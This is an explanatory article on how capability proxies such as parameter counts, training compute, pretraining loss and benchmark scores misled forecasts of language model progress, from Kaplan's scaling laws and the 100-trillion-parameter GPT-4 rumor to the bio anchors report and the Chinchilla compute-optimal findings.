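# How popular capability proxies misled forecasts of language model progress

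## What a capability proxy is and how it can fail

A language model is a computer program that learns from a large body of text to predict what comes next. Its developers then adapt it to answer questions, write code or carry out tasks. Models have improved quickly since 2019, and companies and governments want to know what the next ones will be able to do. Forecasters cannot test a model that does not exist yet, so they work from quantities they can observe or guess in advance, such as its size and training cost.

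Daniel Kokotajlo was in this position in August 2021, when he wrote *What 2026 looks like*, an imagined history of the following five years. ChatGPT did not exist, and the best-known language model was OpenAI's GPT-3, which Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) had described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. To forecast a 2026 model, Kokotajlo had only its likely size, its likely budget and its predecessors' test scores to go on, and the essay relies on such quantities. In it, the largest models of 2023 have about half a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and those of 2025 have trillions of parameters. Kokotajlo later told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that he got the trillions by extrapolating the recent growth of models. The essay also describes chatbots that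 are fun but erratic in 2022 and assistants that handle serious economic tasks in 2026. Kokotajlo had to use his own judgement to link size to these abilities, because a parameter count doesn't show what a model can do.

OpenAI had tested eight models of different sizes on the same tasks. Finnveden's *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020) plotted their scores against how well each model predicted text. It then used a scaling law (a fitted formula that relates prediction error to size, data or computation) to estimate how much computation better prediction would need and what that would cost. Near-perfect scores appeared to require at least 1,000 times more computation, at about $1 billion in 2020 prices, and more probably 100,000 to a million times more. The whole forecast depended on an assumption that Finnveden stated explicitly, that error in predicting text is a good proxy for performance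 on other tasks.

### Inputs, outputs and use

A capability proxy is an easily observed quantity that people use as a stand-in for what a model can do. Psychologists have long had to measure human abilities indirectly too, and *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) uses their vocabulary. In these terms, the ability to reason is a latent construct, a reasoning test is a concrete measurement, and anyone who uses the test to measure reasoning has to justify the connection between the two.

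Input proxies describe the parameters, amount of training text, computation and money that went into a model. They are appealing because they are available early. A company's budget and chip orders give some idea of a model's scale well before anyone can use the model.

Output proxies describe how a finished model performs. They include human ratings, such as votes for the better of two answers, and benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) divides a benchmark into three parts: the ability it is meant to measure, the task and the metric. GSM8K, for example, is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. Its task is a set of grade-school word problems, and its metric is whether the answer matches exactly. The score comes from the task and the metric, so a claim about reasoning is an inference from that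 score.

Use proxies measure what people do with models, such as how much they pay for them or how much work they delegate to them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, titled an August 2026 article on the revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI "An update on AI's most important number". One advantage of revenue is that customers have a reason to notice when a model does not work. But revenue also depends on prices and competitors, and it lags behind capability. Delegation can lag too. According to polling in Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026), people who use AI at work still mostly use it for only part of a task.

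### Parameters, tokens, loss and training compute

Training starts from more or less random parameters and repeatedly adjusts them so that the model predicts its training text a little better. A model's size is its number of parameters. The text is split into tokens, which are often words or parts of words. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a collection of 16.2 billion words, or 22.9 billion tokens, which is about 1.4 tokens per word.

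Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If the token that actually follows had probability p, the loss at that position is −ln p, which is 0 for certainty, 0.69 for an even chance and 4.6 for one chance in a hundred. The pretraining loss is the average over many tokens, usually from text the developers kept out of training. Perplexity is e raised to the loss. One of the smaller GPT-3 models, about the size of its predecessor GPT-2, had a loss of 2.2 on Finnveden's graph. That is a perplexity of about 9, equivalent to guessing among nine equally likely tokens each time.

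Loss is unusual among the proxies because it is an output, measured by running the model, that scaling laws let people predict from inputs. Forecasters therefore often use it as an intermediate step in predicting a test score from a budget.

Training compute is the total arithmetic that goes into training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A simple rule approximates it:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

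The six has a plain origin. To process one token the model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which makes two operations. Learning from the token takes a second pass, backwards through the model, to work out how each parameter should change, and Kaplan and colleagues put the cost of that pass at about twice the first. Two plus four is six. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so

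6 × (175 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁹) ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP.

Brown and colleagues use the unrounded parameter count of 174.6 billion and get 3.14 × 10²³ operations. A machine performing 10¹⁵ operations a second would take about ten years to do that many.

The rule counts tokens twice if a model reads the same text twice. For models that send each token through only a fraction of their parameters, Epoch AI's *Estimation* counts only that fraction. Developers can also divide the same compute differently between model size and training text. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists Google's LaMDA with 137 billion parameters and 674 billion training tokens, and DeepMind's Gopher with 280 billion parameters and 325 billion tokens. Their training compute is almost equal, at about 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP each.

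Often a developer publishes neither number. Epoch AI then estimates compute from the number of chips, their peak speed and how long they ran, allowing for large training runs typically achieving 30 to 50% of peak speed. If those details are also missing, it can estimate compute from benchmark scores, but it warns users to exclude such estimates from any study of how compute relates to benchmarks, because the reasoning would be circular. For its least certain category, which includes GPT-4, the 90% interval spans a factor of 31 in each direction. Input proxies are therefore not always easy to observe, and for recent models they may themselves be guesses.

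A finished model's performance also depends a good deal on post-training, the further training that follows pretraining. It includes instruction tuning, in which the model learns from examples of requests and good responses, and reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer or that pass some check. How much post-training adds depends on the test. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared models before and after post-training. At the same pretraining compute, models without post-training scored close to the best post-trained models on a test heavy in factual knowledge, but far below them on mathematics and following instructions. A forecaster who knows only the pretraining compute is therefore missing much more information about performance on mathematics and following instructions than on factual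 knowledge.

### Four ways of failing

A proxy's relation to capability can change, even if everyone measures the proxy correctly. Engine size, for example, was a decent guide to a car's power until turbochargers let small engines match large ones. Zhang and colleagues tested for this kind of change in language models. For each level of pretraining compute, they estimated a near-best score that only 2% of post-trained models should exceed. They fitted this boundary to models from one period and then checked it against models from the next. If nothing had changed, about 2% of the newer models would also have scored above it. On four of six benchmarks, the share stayed within two percentage points of that. On hard mathematics problems, the boundary kept rising, so forecasts based on the old curve would have been too low. These results show that a proxy can become outdated for one ability while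 remaining usable for another. However, the periods run only to March 2025 and the models are all ones that anyone can download, so the four stable results may not hold for the strongest commercial systems.

A benchmark has a maximum score, so it can't show which of two models is better if both exceed what it tests. None of the tests in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* stretched the limits of human ability, and Finnveden pointed out that no score on them could be direct evidence of superhuman performance. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, distinguished between models for a long time but is now "clearly saturated", according to Epoch AI. A reader who looks only at scores levelling off near the maximum may conclude that progress has stopped, even if models are still improving.

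Call-centre staff whose bonus depends on short calls learn to hang up on difficult customers. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after a remark Charles Goodhart made about monetary policy in 1975. The usual version now is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces the law's later wording through Keith Hoskin to Marilyn Strathern in 1997. In AI, the slang term is "benchmaxxing", which means that developers chase high benchmark scores while their models lag at the abilities those scores are meant to measure. Epoch AI treats this as an extreme case.

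*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) models a measure as the true goal plus some discrepancy, and proves that the effect of optimizing the measure depends on the tail of the discrepancy, meaning how often very large discrepancies occur. If they are rare enough, the highest scorers are mostly good, but if the tail is long, the highest scorers are increasingly cases where the measure was badly wrong. Optimizing the measure further is then useless for the goal (the weak form of the law) or actively harmful to it (the strong form). This affects forecasters even though they don't optimize the measure themselves, because they rely on scores produced by developers who do.

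*Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a coach who picks basketball players by height alone and gets a tall team. Height is related to playing well but isn't the same thing, and a capability proxy may likewise measure something other than what the forecaster cares about.

Pretraining loss does not always track performance on individual tasks. Brown and colleagues wrote that it "correlates well with many downstream tasks", meaning tasks other than predicting text, and Finnveden's method relied on that correlation. Later work found it less consistent. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that loss can fall smoothly while performance on individual tasks improves, levels off or gets worse. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) concludes that most tasks have no predictable scaling law. However, *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that models with equal loss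 have equal capabilities, even across different architectures, as long as the pretraining data stays the same. That makes loss useful inside one laboratory, but less useful to an outsider comparing two companies that train on different, secret data.

Benchmarks are closer to what people want from a model, but often only slightly. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for construct validity, the degree to which a score supports a claim about the ability in question. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and only about half of the benchmark articles offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to. Small features of a test can also limit what its scores predict. AIME, a mathematics competition that many developers use as a benchmark, forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A good score would not predict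 how well a model handles larger numbers.

### Why a good ranking can make a bad forecast

Any of these failures can make a forecast too high or too low. An old compute curve underestimates progress when training methods improve, and a test score overstates capability when models are heavily optimised for the test. The choice of curve also matters. Finnveden fitted both straight lines and S-curves to the same few points, and expected the straight lines to reach scores above 90% too early and the S-curves, if anything, too late.

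A proxy's success at sorting existing models is also weak evidence in its favor. In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) tried to predict the benchmark scores of 92 open models. On GSM8K, a set of math word problems, guessing the median score every time gave an average error of 15.7 percentage points. Using each model's size and number of training tokens cut the error to 6.0 points, and adding details of its design and data cut it only to 5.1. Almost any measure that grows with model size would have looked good in such a comparison. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that some statistical methods meant to extract underlying abilities from many benchmark scores often extract a stand-in for model size instead.

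To rank existing models, a proxy only has to keep them in roughly the right order. A forecaster also has to predict the proxy itself, and its relation to capability has to hold for models larger than any in the data and perhaps built differently. *Embedded Agency* makes a related distinction. If a proxy is only loosely correlated with the goal, one can allow for that by expecting less of the top scorers, but it is much harder to anticipate a relation that breaks down outside the observed range. Liu and colleagues say their method is for interpolation, within about 10 million to 100 billion parameters and 50 billion to 3 trillion tokens. Kokotajlo had to extrapolate. In the scenario he describes in *What 2026 looks like*, the largest training run as of 2024 used 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 160 times the compute of GPT-3.

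## 2019 to 2021: model size becomes the measure of progress

Kokotajlo had a steep trend to extrapolate in 2021. Brown and colleagues gave the sizes of the leading models before GPT-3 as 100 million parameters, 300 million, 1.5 billion (OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019), 8 billion, 11 billion and 17 billion. GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion. Each step had brought better writing or better test scores, so anyone could have ranked the models quite well from their parameter counts alone.

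Model size worked as a measure of progress partly because developers changed little else. OpenAI trained all eight versions of GPT-3 on the same amount of text, with nearly the same design. Larger versions therefore used more training compute, and the parameter count reflected both size and compute. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, scores rose smoothly with size. With a few worked examples in its prompt, the largest version got 71% right, beating systems that other researchers had trained specially for such questions.

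GPT-3 also proved some sceptics of scaling wrong. In the LAMBADA test, a model has to supply the last word of a passage, which often depends on something much earlier. Shortly before GPT-3, doubling model size had raised the record by only 1.5%, and some researchers concluded from this one small gain that ever more hardware and data was "not the path forward". GPT-3 beat the record by 8 points without examples and by 18 with them.

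Even so, larger models did not always score higher. A GPT-3 version with 2.7 billion parameters, given examples in its prompt, did better on LAMBADA than Microsoft's Turing-NLG, which had 17 billion. On Natural Questions, a question-answering test, the full GPT-3 scored 29.9 with examples in its prompt, while Google's T5, with 11 billion parameters, scored 34.5 after extra training for the task.

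*The AI Index 2021 Annual Report*, a yearly survey of the field, reproduced an easy-to-read graph from the GPT-3 article that shows average accuracy on 42 benchmarks rising with the number of parameters. Brown and colleagues had warned against treating that average as a rigorous or meaningful benchmark.

### What the scaling laws recommended

Kaplan and colleagues had put the trend into mathematical form in January 2020, a few months before GPT-3. They trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, leaving out of the count those that only encode vocabulary and word position, and fitted three formulas for pretraining loss:

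loss ≈ (8.8 × 10¹³ / parameters)^0.076

loss ≈ (5.4 × 10¹³ / training tokens)^0.095

loss ≈ (3.1 × 10⁸ / training compute)^0.050

Each formula applies when that one quantity is the bottleneck. The third also assumes that the developer divides the compute optimally. Its unit of compute is the petaflop/s-day (8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP).

The exponents are small, so the loss falls slowly as scale increases. Ten times the parameters cuts the loss by about 16%, ten times the tokens by 20% and ten times the compute by 11%. Halving the loss through size alone would take roughly 9,000 times as many parameters. The formulas attracted forecasters because of their regularity. GPT-3 extended the compute trend by a factor of a hundred and fell only slightly off the line.

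The shape of a model hardly mattered either. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of GPT-2's design, which has 48 narrower layers. An outsider could therefore ignore the architecture and count parameters.

Kaplan and colleagues then worked out how to divide a growing amount of compute between model size and training data. The best model size grew in proportion to compute^0.73, and the number of training tokens in proportion to compute^0.27. With ten times the compute, a developer should make the model about five times larger and train it on only about twice as much text.

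As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, this advice looks odd at first, because the exponent for tokens is larger than the one for parameters. The reason lies in a fourth formula, which describes how loss falls during training:

loss ≈ (6.5 × 10¹³ / parameters)^0.077 + (2,100 / training steps)^0.76

The second term shrinks quickly as the number of training steps (rounds of adjustments to the parameters) grows, and after that only a larger model can lower the loss by much. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that a developer should stop training while the loss was still about 10% above the level where it would eventually settle, and use the compute saved to train a larger model. Compared with a more typical practice of training to within 2% of that level, their method needed a model 2.7 times larger but reached the same loss with 65% less compute. "Big models may be more important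 than big data," they wrote. Experiments published in 2022 showed that they had given too little weight to training text.

They did not expect the formulas to hold forever. They advised increasing the amount of training text so slowly that, at some scale, the compute formula would predict a lower loss than the token formula allowed. They put this contradiction at around 10⁴ petaflop/s-days and a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten. GPT-3's training already used more than a third of that compute. They also had no theory to explain the fits, and admitted that this made it hard to tell when to trust the formulas. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise treats a scaling law as a local empirical model and warns against reading it as a universal theorem.

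### The race after GPT-3

Brown and colleagues cited the scaling laws as their reason for training much larger models on many fewer tokens than usual. The results made others want to train even larger models. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) records a workshop about GPT-3 at which one participant said that the growth of capability with scale "feels like a law of physics or thermodynamics". Several other participants expected this growth to continue in much larger models.

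Jurassic-1, released in 2021, had 178 billion parameters, 3 billion more than GPT-3. Microsoft and NVIDIA then built Megatron-Turing NLG, with 530 billion. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (Smith, Patwary and colleagues, 2022) opens with a graph of model size over time and introduces the model as three times larger than GPT-3. Building a model of this size was an engineering feat. Training took about 20 bytes of memory per parameter, more than 10 terabytes in all, and a single copy of the model occupied 280 NVIDIA processors.

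But the training text had not grown. The proportions that Smith and colleagues give for their data sources imply about 270 billion tokens, slightly fewer than for GPT-3. By the usual rule, training took roughly 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP, or 10⁴ petaflop/s-days. Kaplan and colleagues had expected their formulas to conflict at that amount of compute.

DeepMind presented Gopher in December 2021. Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Language Models*, compared it with its rivals on RACE-h, a multiple-choice reading exam for high-school students:

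| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | RACE-h accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller Gopher version | 7.1 billion | 300 billion | 30.6% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 46.8% |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | about 270 billion | 47.9% |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 71.6% |

Megatron-Turing NLG was three times the size of GPT-3 and scored about one point higher. Gopher, at roughly half the size of Megatron-Turing NLG, scored almost 24 points more than it did. Better data probably explains part of this, but the smaller version of Gopher used the same data and did badly, so Rae and colleagues credited the combination of data and scale. All four models scored lower than ALBERT, a 223-million-parameter model that other researchers had trained for this exam. An ensemble of ALBERT models scored 90.5%. Size still mattered somewhat, since Megatron-Turing NLG beat Gopher by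 0.2 to 4.1 points on three tests of common sense.

Rae and colleagues also isolated the effect of size more cleanly by training six models on the same 300 billion tokens (a later compilation puts Gopher's total at 325 billion). They compared Gopher, the largest, with the best of the others on 152 tasks. Gopher's score was more than 25% higher on 79 tasks, higher by a smaller margin on 57, and no better on the other 16. The gains were large in medicine, science and the humanities but small in mathematics, logic and common sense. In high-school mathematics and abstract algebra, Gopher did worse than smaller models.

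"Scaling Language Models: Methods, Analysis & Insights from Training Gopher" (2021) judged it unlikely that scale alone would bring breakthroughs in some kinds of mathematical and logical reasoning. This was a sensible conclusion about size, but it would have been a bad forecast for language models in general, because developers later raised mathematics scores a great deal through post-training.

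### Trillions of parameters that did less

A dense model such as GPT-3 uses all its parameters on every token. A sparse model has many alternative blocks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Adding experts increases the number of parameters but adds little computation per token.

Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, took this idea to its extreme by sending each token to a single expert in each sparse layer. They cited the scaling laws as inspiration and set out to maximize the parameter count. They hypothesized that parameters matter separately from the total amount of computation, and their experiments gave this some support. One of their models, with 128 experts per sparse layer, used the same amount of computation per token as T5-Base, a dense model. After 100,000 training steps, it had clearly overtaken T5-Base and was about level with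 the larger T5-Large, which trained about half as fast.

But a sparse parameter added much less than a dense one. The largest sparse models had up to a trillion parameters and trained four times as fast as T5-XXL, a dense model with about 11 billion. According to Kaplan and colleagues' formulas, 90 times more parameters should cut the loss by about 29%, while a fourfold saving in compute is equivalent to a cut of only about 7%. The comparison is rough, because T5 learns to fill in missing words instead of predicting the next one. Still, the difference is too big to justify plotting sparse and dense parameter counts on the same graph. Smith and colleagues also distinguished the two, calling their own model the largest "monolithic" one. They wrote that sparse models with more parameters existed, but that it was unclear whether those parameters were as useful.

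Epoch AI graphed the sizes of 237 notable machine learning systems from 1952 to 2022. It described model size as relevant to forecasting AI capabilities. The typical size doubled about every 40 months until 2018. A single line through the later systems gave a doubling time of four months.

The trend line for model size was misleading because most of the apparent speed came from GPT-3's sudden jump and the other very large models that followed. From 2020 there were many models below 20 billion parameters and many above 70 billion, but very few in between, which Epoch AI called the parameter gap. Model size doubled every eight months below the gap, but the 27 largest systems, which were above it, showed no clear growth, and the best estimate was a slight decline.

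Epoch AI suggested two explanations for the scarcity of medium-sized models. One is that models above 20 billion parameters need different methods for splitting work across chips, which makes medium-sized models poor value. The other is that researchers build the cheapest model that will beat their competitors, so those competing with GPT-3 had to match its size, while others could build much smaller models. If the second explanation is right, parameter counts partly reflected which competitor a laboratory was trying to beat.

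### The 100-trillion-parameter rumor

Extrapolating from GPT-3 in mid-2020 with the four-month doubling time gives a model with 100 trillion parameters in mid-2023. Many people came to believe that GPT-4 would be about that size, although they got the number from someone at a chip company rather than from this extrapolation.

The 100-trillion-parameter figure for GPT-4 came from Knight's *A New Chip Cluster Will Make Massive AI Models Possible* (2021), a Wired article about the hardware company Cerebras. Cerebras's chief executive, Andrew Feldman, told Knight, "From talking to OpenAI, GPT-4 will be about 100 trillion parameters." He added that it would not be ready for several years. His claim was secondhand, and Cerebras had just announced a machine for models of up to 120 trillion parameters. Knight also asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and an investor in Cerebras, whether a model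 100 times larger than GPT-3 would necessarily be smarter. Altman was optimistic but said it was hard to be sure.

On September 11, 2021 the writer Alberto Romero turned the remark into a headline, *GPT-4 Will Have 100 Trillion Parameters*. The headline dropped the word "about", and the text changed "several years" to "a few years". The article drew about 100,000 views. Altman denied the figure soon afterwards at an online meetup, but he asked the audience not to repeat what he said. Romero published the denial in April 2022 and later added a notice to the original article.

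The correction did little to stop the claim. In *GPT-4: A Viral Case of AI Misinformation*, Romero apologized for his part and wrote that the claim spread most widely after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, when the denial was already public. Two images comparing GPT-3 with a vastly larger GPT-4 got 5 million views on Twitter. A January 2023 post, reproduced in The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO dampens expectations for GPT-4 and AI text detectors*, said GPT-4 would make ChatGPT "look like a toy" and cited the two parameter counts as evidence.

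That month, according to Futurism, Altman called the figure "complete bullshit" in an interview and said people were "begging to be disappointed". Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, posted a parody of the image. According to The Decoder, Altman had already hinted in September 2021 that GPT-4 might improve more through efficiency and data quality than through size.

The training compute required would also have raised doubts. A dense model with 100 trillion parameters, trained on no more text than GPT-3, would need about 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 570 times GPT-3's training compute. If OpenAI had also added text, as Kaplan and colleagues advised, the model would have needed about 6,000 times as much compute as GPT-3. A sparse model could have needed far less, but its parameter count would then have been a poor guide to its ability. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 without disclosing its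 size. It was a big improvement on GPT-3, so people who expected a much better model were right, even though many of them had believed a false parameter count.

### Parameters and synapses

The figure of 100 trillion was also attractive because it is a common estimate of the number of synapses, the connections between nerve cells, in a human brain. Cerebras (2021) announced its machine as the first "brain-scale" AI solution and described parameters as "synapse equivalents". By that measure, the largest existing hardware clusters had reached about 1% of human scale. In the announcement, Rick Stevens of Argonne National Laboratory said of language models that "the more parameters, the better the results".

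The growth figures in this publicity were inconsistent. Feldman told VentureBeat (2021) that models had become 1,000 times larger in two years, while his company's announcement said three. TechRadar's *The world's largest chip is creating AI networks* described those networks in its headline as "larger than the human brain", but Feldman had told Knight that Cerebras tested its machine with "synthetic parameters" and had not trained a model of that size.

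A parameter resembles a synapse in that both affect how strongly one unit influences another. But an untrained network has no useful abilities, however many parameters it has, so anyone using the brain to predict AI capability also needs to estimate how much training a brain-sized model would require.

### Biological anchors

In a 2020 report on "biological anchors", Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to forecast when transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, would become affordable to train. For several of the estimates, Cotra started from the brain's computing power to gauge how large a model might have to be, then used scaling laws to estimate how much compute it would take to train. Model size was only an intermediate step in the report's forecast, which was about compute.

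*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026) describes the rest of the method as simple division. Cotra estimated how fast available compute was growing and how much a human-level system would need, then calculated when available compute would reach that amount. Because the amount needed was very uncertain, Cotra took a weighted average of several estimates, called anchors. Some depended on whether the system had to plan over seconds or years. The most extreme anchor counted the computation in the brains of all animals throughout evolution.

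Cotra's forecast measured the supply of compute as effective compute, which is actual compute multiplied by gains from better algorithms. If a new method trains an equally good model with half the arithmetic, effective compute doubles. The central estimate put human-level AI in the 2050s, but by 2022 Cotra had moved it to 2040.

Alexander thinks the report got most of the difficult things right. Progress did come largely from compute, and it was smooth enough to measure. Cotra was also close on how much companies would spend and how fast the price of computation would fall. Alexander's figures come from a 2025 review by John Crox, who compared the assumptions in Cotra's report and in a 2023 update by Tom Davidson with data from Epoch AI. The forecasts had effective compute growing 3.6-fold a year, but it actually grew 10.7-fold. Over five years, that is a 140,000-fold increase instead of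 a 600-fold one.

Most of the error came from underestimating how quickly algorithms would improve. Cotra had assumed they would become about 30% more efficient each year, but Epoch AI's figure was 200%, a threefold gain. Longer training runs, which the forecasts had ignored, added to the gap. When Crox put the new numbers into Davidson's model, the model's predicted date for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030.

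The 30% came from another proxy, the compute needed to match AlexNet, a well-known image classifier from 2012. Cotra relied mainly on a study which found that this compute had halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2019, an improvement of about 68% a year. Cotra then lowered the rate, reasoning that researchers can optimize directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a transformative system that nobody has built. The concern was reasonable, but lowering the rate made the forecast worse. Later research found that measured algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks, and matching AlexNet had become an easy one. Cotra had acknowledged that this part of the model had the least research behind it.

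Critics at the time had different complaints. Eliezer Yudkowsky distrusted the anchors altogether and expected a new paradigm to make the calculation irrelevant. Alexander replies that no such shift has happened, but grants that Yudkowsky was right to expect earlier dates. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that an elaborate model could depend on one or two weakly supported numbers, and mentioned algorithmic progress almost in passing. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research objected that Cotra had entered such numbers as single values instead of ranges, which made the result overconfident. The model had given less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those forecasters now consider most likely.

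Alexander's verdict is limited because human-level AI had not arrived when he wrote in February 2026, so he could compare Cotra's date only with newer forecasts. The growth rates are firmer evidence because Epoch AI could measure them. Alexander also concedes that the anchors may have worked by luck, since the highest and lowest roughly cancelled out and left an average near the most plausible one.

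A reader, David Schneider-Joseph, raised another problem, which Alexander passed on in *Open Thread 422* (2026). Cotra had estimated that the AI of 2020 was a few hundred times less efficient than the brain, partly by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Schneider-Joseph pointed out that most of these comparisons had little to do with the algorithms of 2020, and would have given a very similar answer 20 years earlier or later.

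## 2022 to 2024: compute-optimal training separates size from capability

Developers in 2020 and 2021 followed Kaplan and colleagues' advice and put most of their extra compute into larger models and hardly any into more training text. In March 2022, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind reported in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that this advice was wrong. They looked for the compute-optimal split between parameters and tokens, the one that gives the lowest pretraining loss for a fixed amount of training compute, and concluded that the leading models were several times too large for the compute used to train them. They then trained Chinchilla with about the same compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher but a quarter of the parameters, and it beat Gopher on nearly every test.

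### Estimating the best split

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They used three methods to estimate the best way to split a compute budget between model size and training tokens.

For one estimate, "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" trained models of various sizes, each for four different lengths, the longest 16 times the shortest. It then found the model size and number of training tokens that gave the lowest loss at each of 1,500 amounts of compute. Both grew in proportion to compute^0.50.

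In another analysis, they fixed nine compute budgets and varied the model size within each, so that a larger model had to train on fewer tokens. At every budget, the loss was lowest at an intermediate size. Smaller models lacked the capacity to predict the text well, and larger models had seen too little of it. The best size grew in proportion to compute^0.49.

They also fitted a single formula to the final losses of all these runs:

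loss ≈ 1.69 + 406.4 / parameters^0.34 + 410.7 / training tokens^0.28

The 1.69 is an estimate of how unpredictable the text itself is, and no model's loss can fall below it. The middle term is the loss added by limited model size, and the last is the loss added by limited training text. Because these terms are added together, reducing one does not reduce the other. The formula implies that the best model size grows in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.46.

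All three estimates are well below Kaplan and colleagues' 0.73. With ten times the compute, Hoffmann and colleagues would make the model about three times larger and train it on about three times as much text. The ratio of tokens to parameters then stays nearly constant, at about 20 to 1. Combined with the usual rule for training compute, this gives a simple way to work out the best size from a budget:

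best number of parameters ≈ √(training compute / 120)

By the rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter, OpenAI should have used GPT-3's compute to train a model with about 51 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. A trillion-parameter model is compute-optimal only at about 20 trillion tokens and 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than 200 times the compute used to train Gopher.

### Chinchilla against Gopher

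The estimated optimal model size for Gopher's compute budget was between 40 and 70 billion parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues chose 70 billion and trained Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion tokens.

| Test | Gopher (280 billion parameters) | Chinchilla (70 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench, average of 62 varied tasks | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| RACE-h, reading exam | 71.6% | 82.3% |
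| Natural Questions, with 64 examples | 28.2% | 35.5% |
| LAMBADA, last word of a passage | 74.5% | 77.4% |
| HellaSwag, common sense | 79.2% | 80.8% |

The MMLU score also exceeded the 63.4% that 73 competitive forecasters had predicted, on average, for the best model in June 2023, 15 months later.

Chinchilla did worse than Gopher on only four of the 57 MMLU subjects, among them college mathematics and formal logic. Its gains over Gopher on common-sense tests were small, and the two models tied on one of them. Megatron-Turing NLG, more than seven times Chinchilla's size, scored 0.2 points higher than Chinchilla on that test but lower on the other common-sense tests given to both. Hoffmann and colleagues note that GPT-3 and Megatron-Turing NLG were tested on the RACE-h exam with a different prompt format from Gopher's, so part of Gopher's 24-point lead over them may come from the format.

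Gopher and Chinchilla differed in more than size and amount of training text. Chinchilla had a newer optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), a slightly different tokenizer and a slightly different mix of data. More training text makes it more likely that some test passages were in it, so Hoffmann and colleagues gave less weight to tests of how well the models predict text. They also had only one pair of models at large scale. But a smaller experiment supports their conclusion. Using 10²¹ FLOP for each, they trained a model with 4.7 billion parameters, about the size Kaplan and colleagues' law recommended, and one with 2.8 billion, the size their own estimate recommended. The smaller model finished with the lower loss.

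### A 100-trillion-parameter model in the formula

The formula makes it possible to check how good the rumored 100-trillion-parameter GPT-4 would have been. Suppose OpenAI had built it as a dense model and trained it on GPT-3's 300 billion tokens. Training would have taken about 300 times Chinchilla's compute. The predicted losses are

100 trillion parameters: 1.69 + 0.007 + 0.251 ≈ 1.95

Chinchilla: 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

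Limited size adds almost nothing to the huge model's loss, but limited text still adds its full amount. Even an infinitely large model trained on 300 billion tokens would have a loss of at least 1.941, slightly higher than Chinchilla's 1.937.

Differences this small depend on the formula's constants, which were slightly wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the training runs from a published graph, reading each model's size and compute from the position of its dot and its loss from the color. They noticed that Hoffmann and colleagues' formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter, while the other two methods gave about 20, roughly the ratio used to train Chinchilla. Hoffmann and colleagues had also reported a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the size exponent, which would have required some 600,000 training runs to estimate so precisely.

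Rounding caused part of the trouble. Cutting the token exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 raises the text penalty by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The rest came from the fitting program, which had stopped before it found the best constants, as Hoffmann's team confirmed. Besiroglu and colleagues' own fit is

loss ≈ 1.8172 + 482.01 / parameters^0.3478 + 2085.43 / training tokens^0.3658

It recommends about 20 tokens per parameter, in agreement with the other methods. With these constants, the comparison becomes

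100 trillion parameters: 1.817 + 0.007 + 0.132 ≈ 1.96

Chinchilla: 1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075 ≈ 1.97

Under the corrected formula, the huge model now has the lower predicted loss, but by less than 0.02. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens would reach the same loss of 1.96 with only twice Chinchilla's compute, so nearly all of the huge model's extra compute would still have been wasted.

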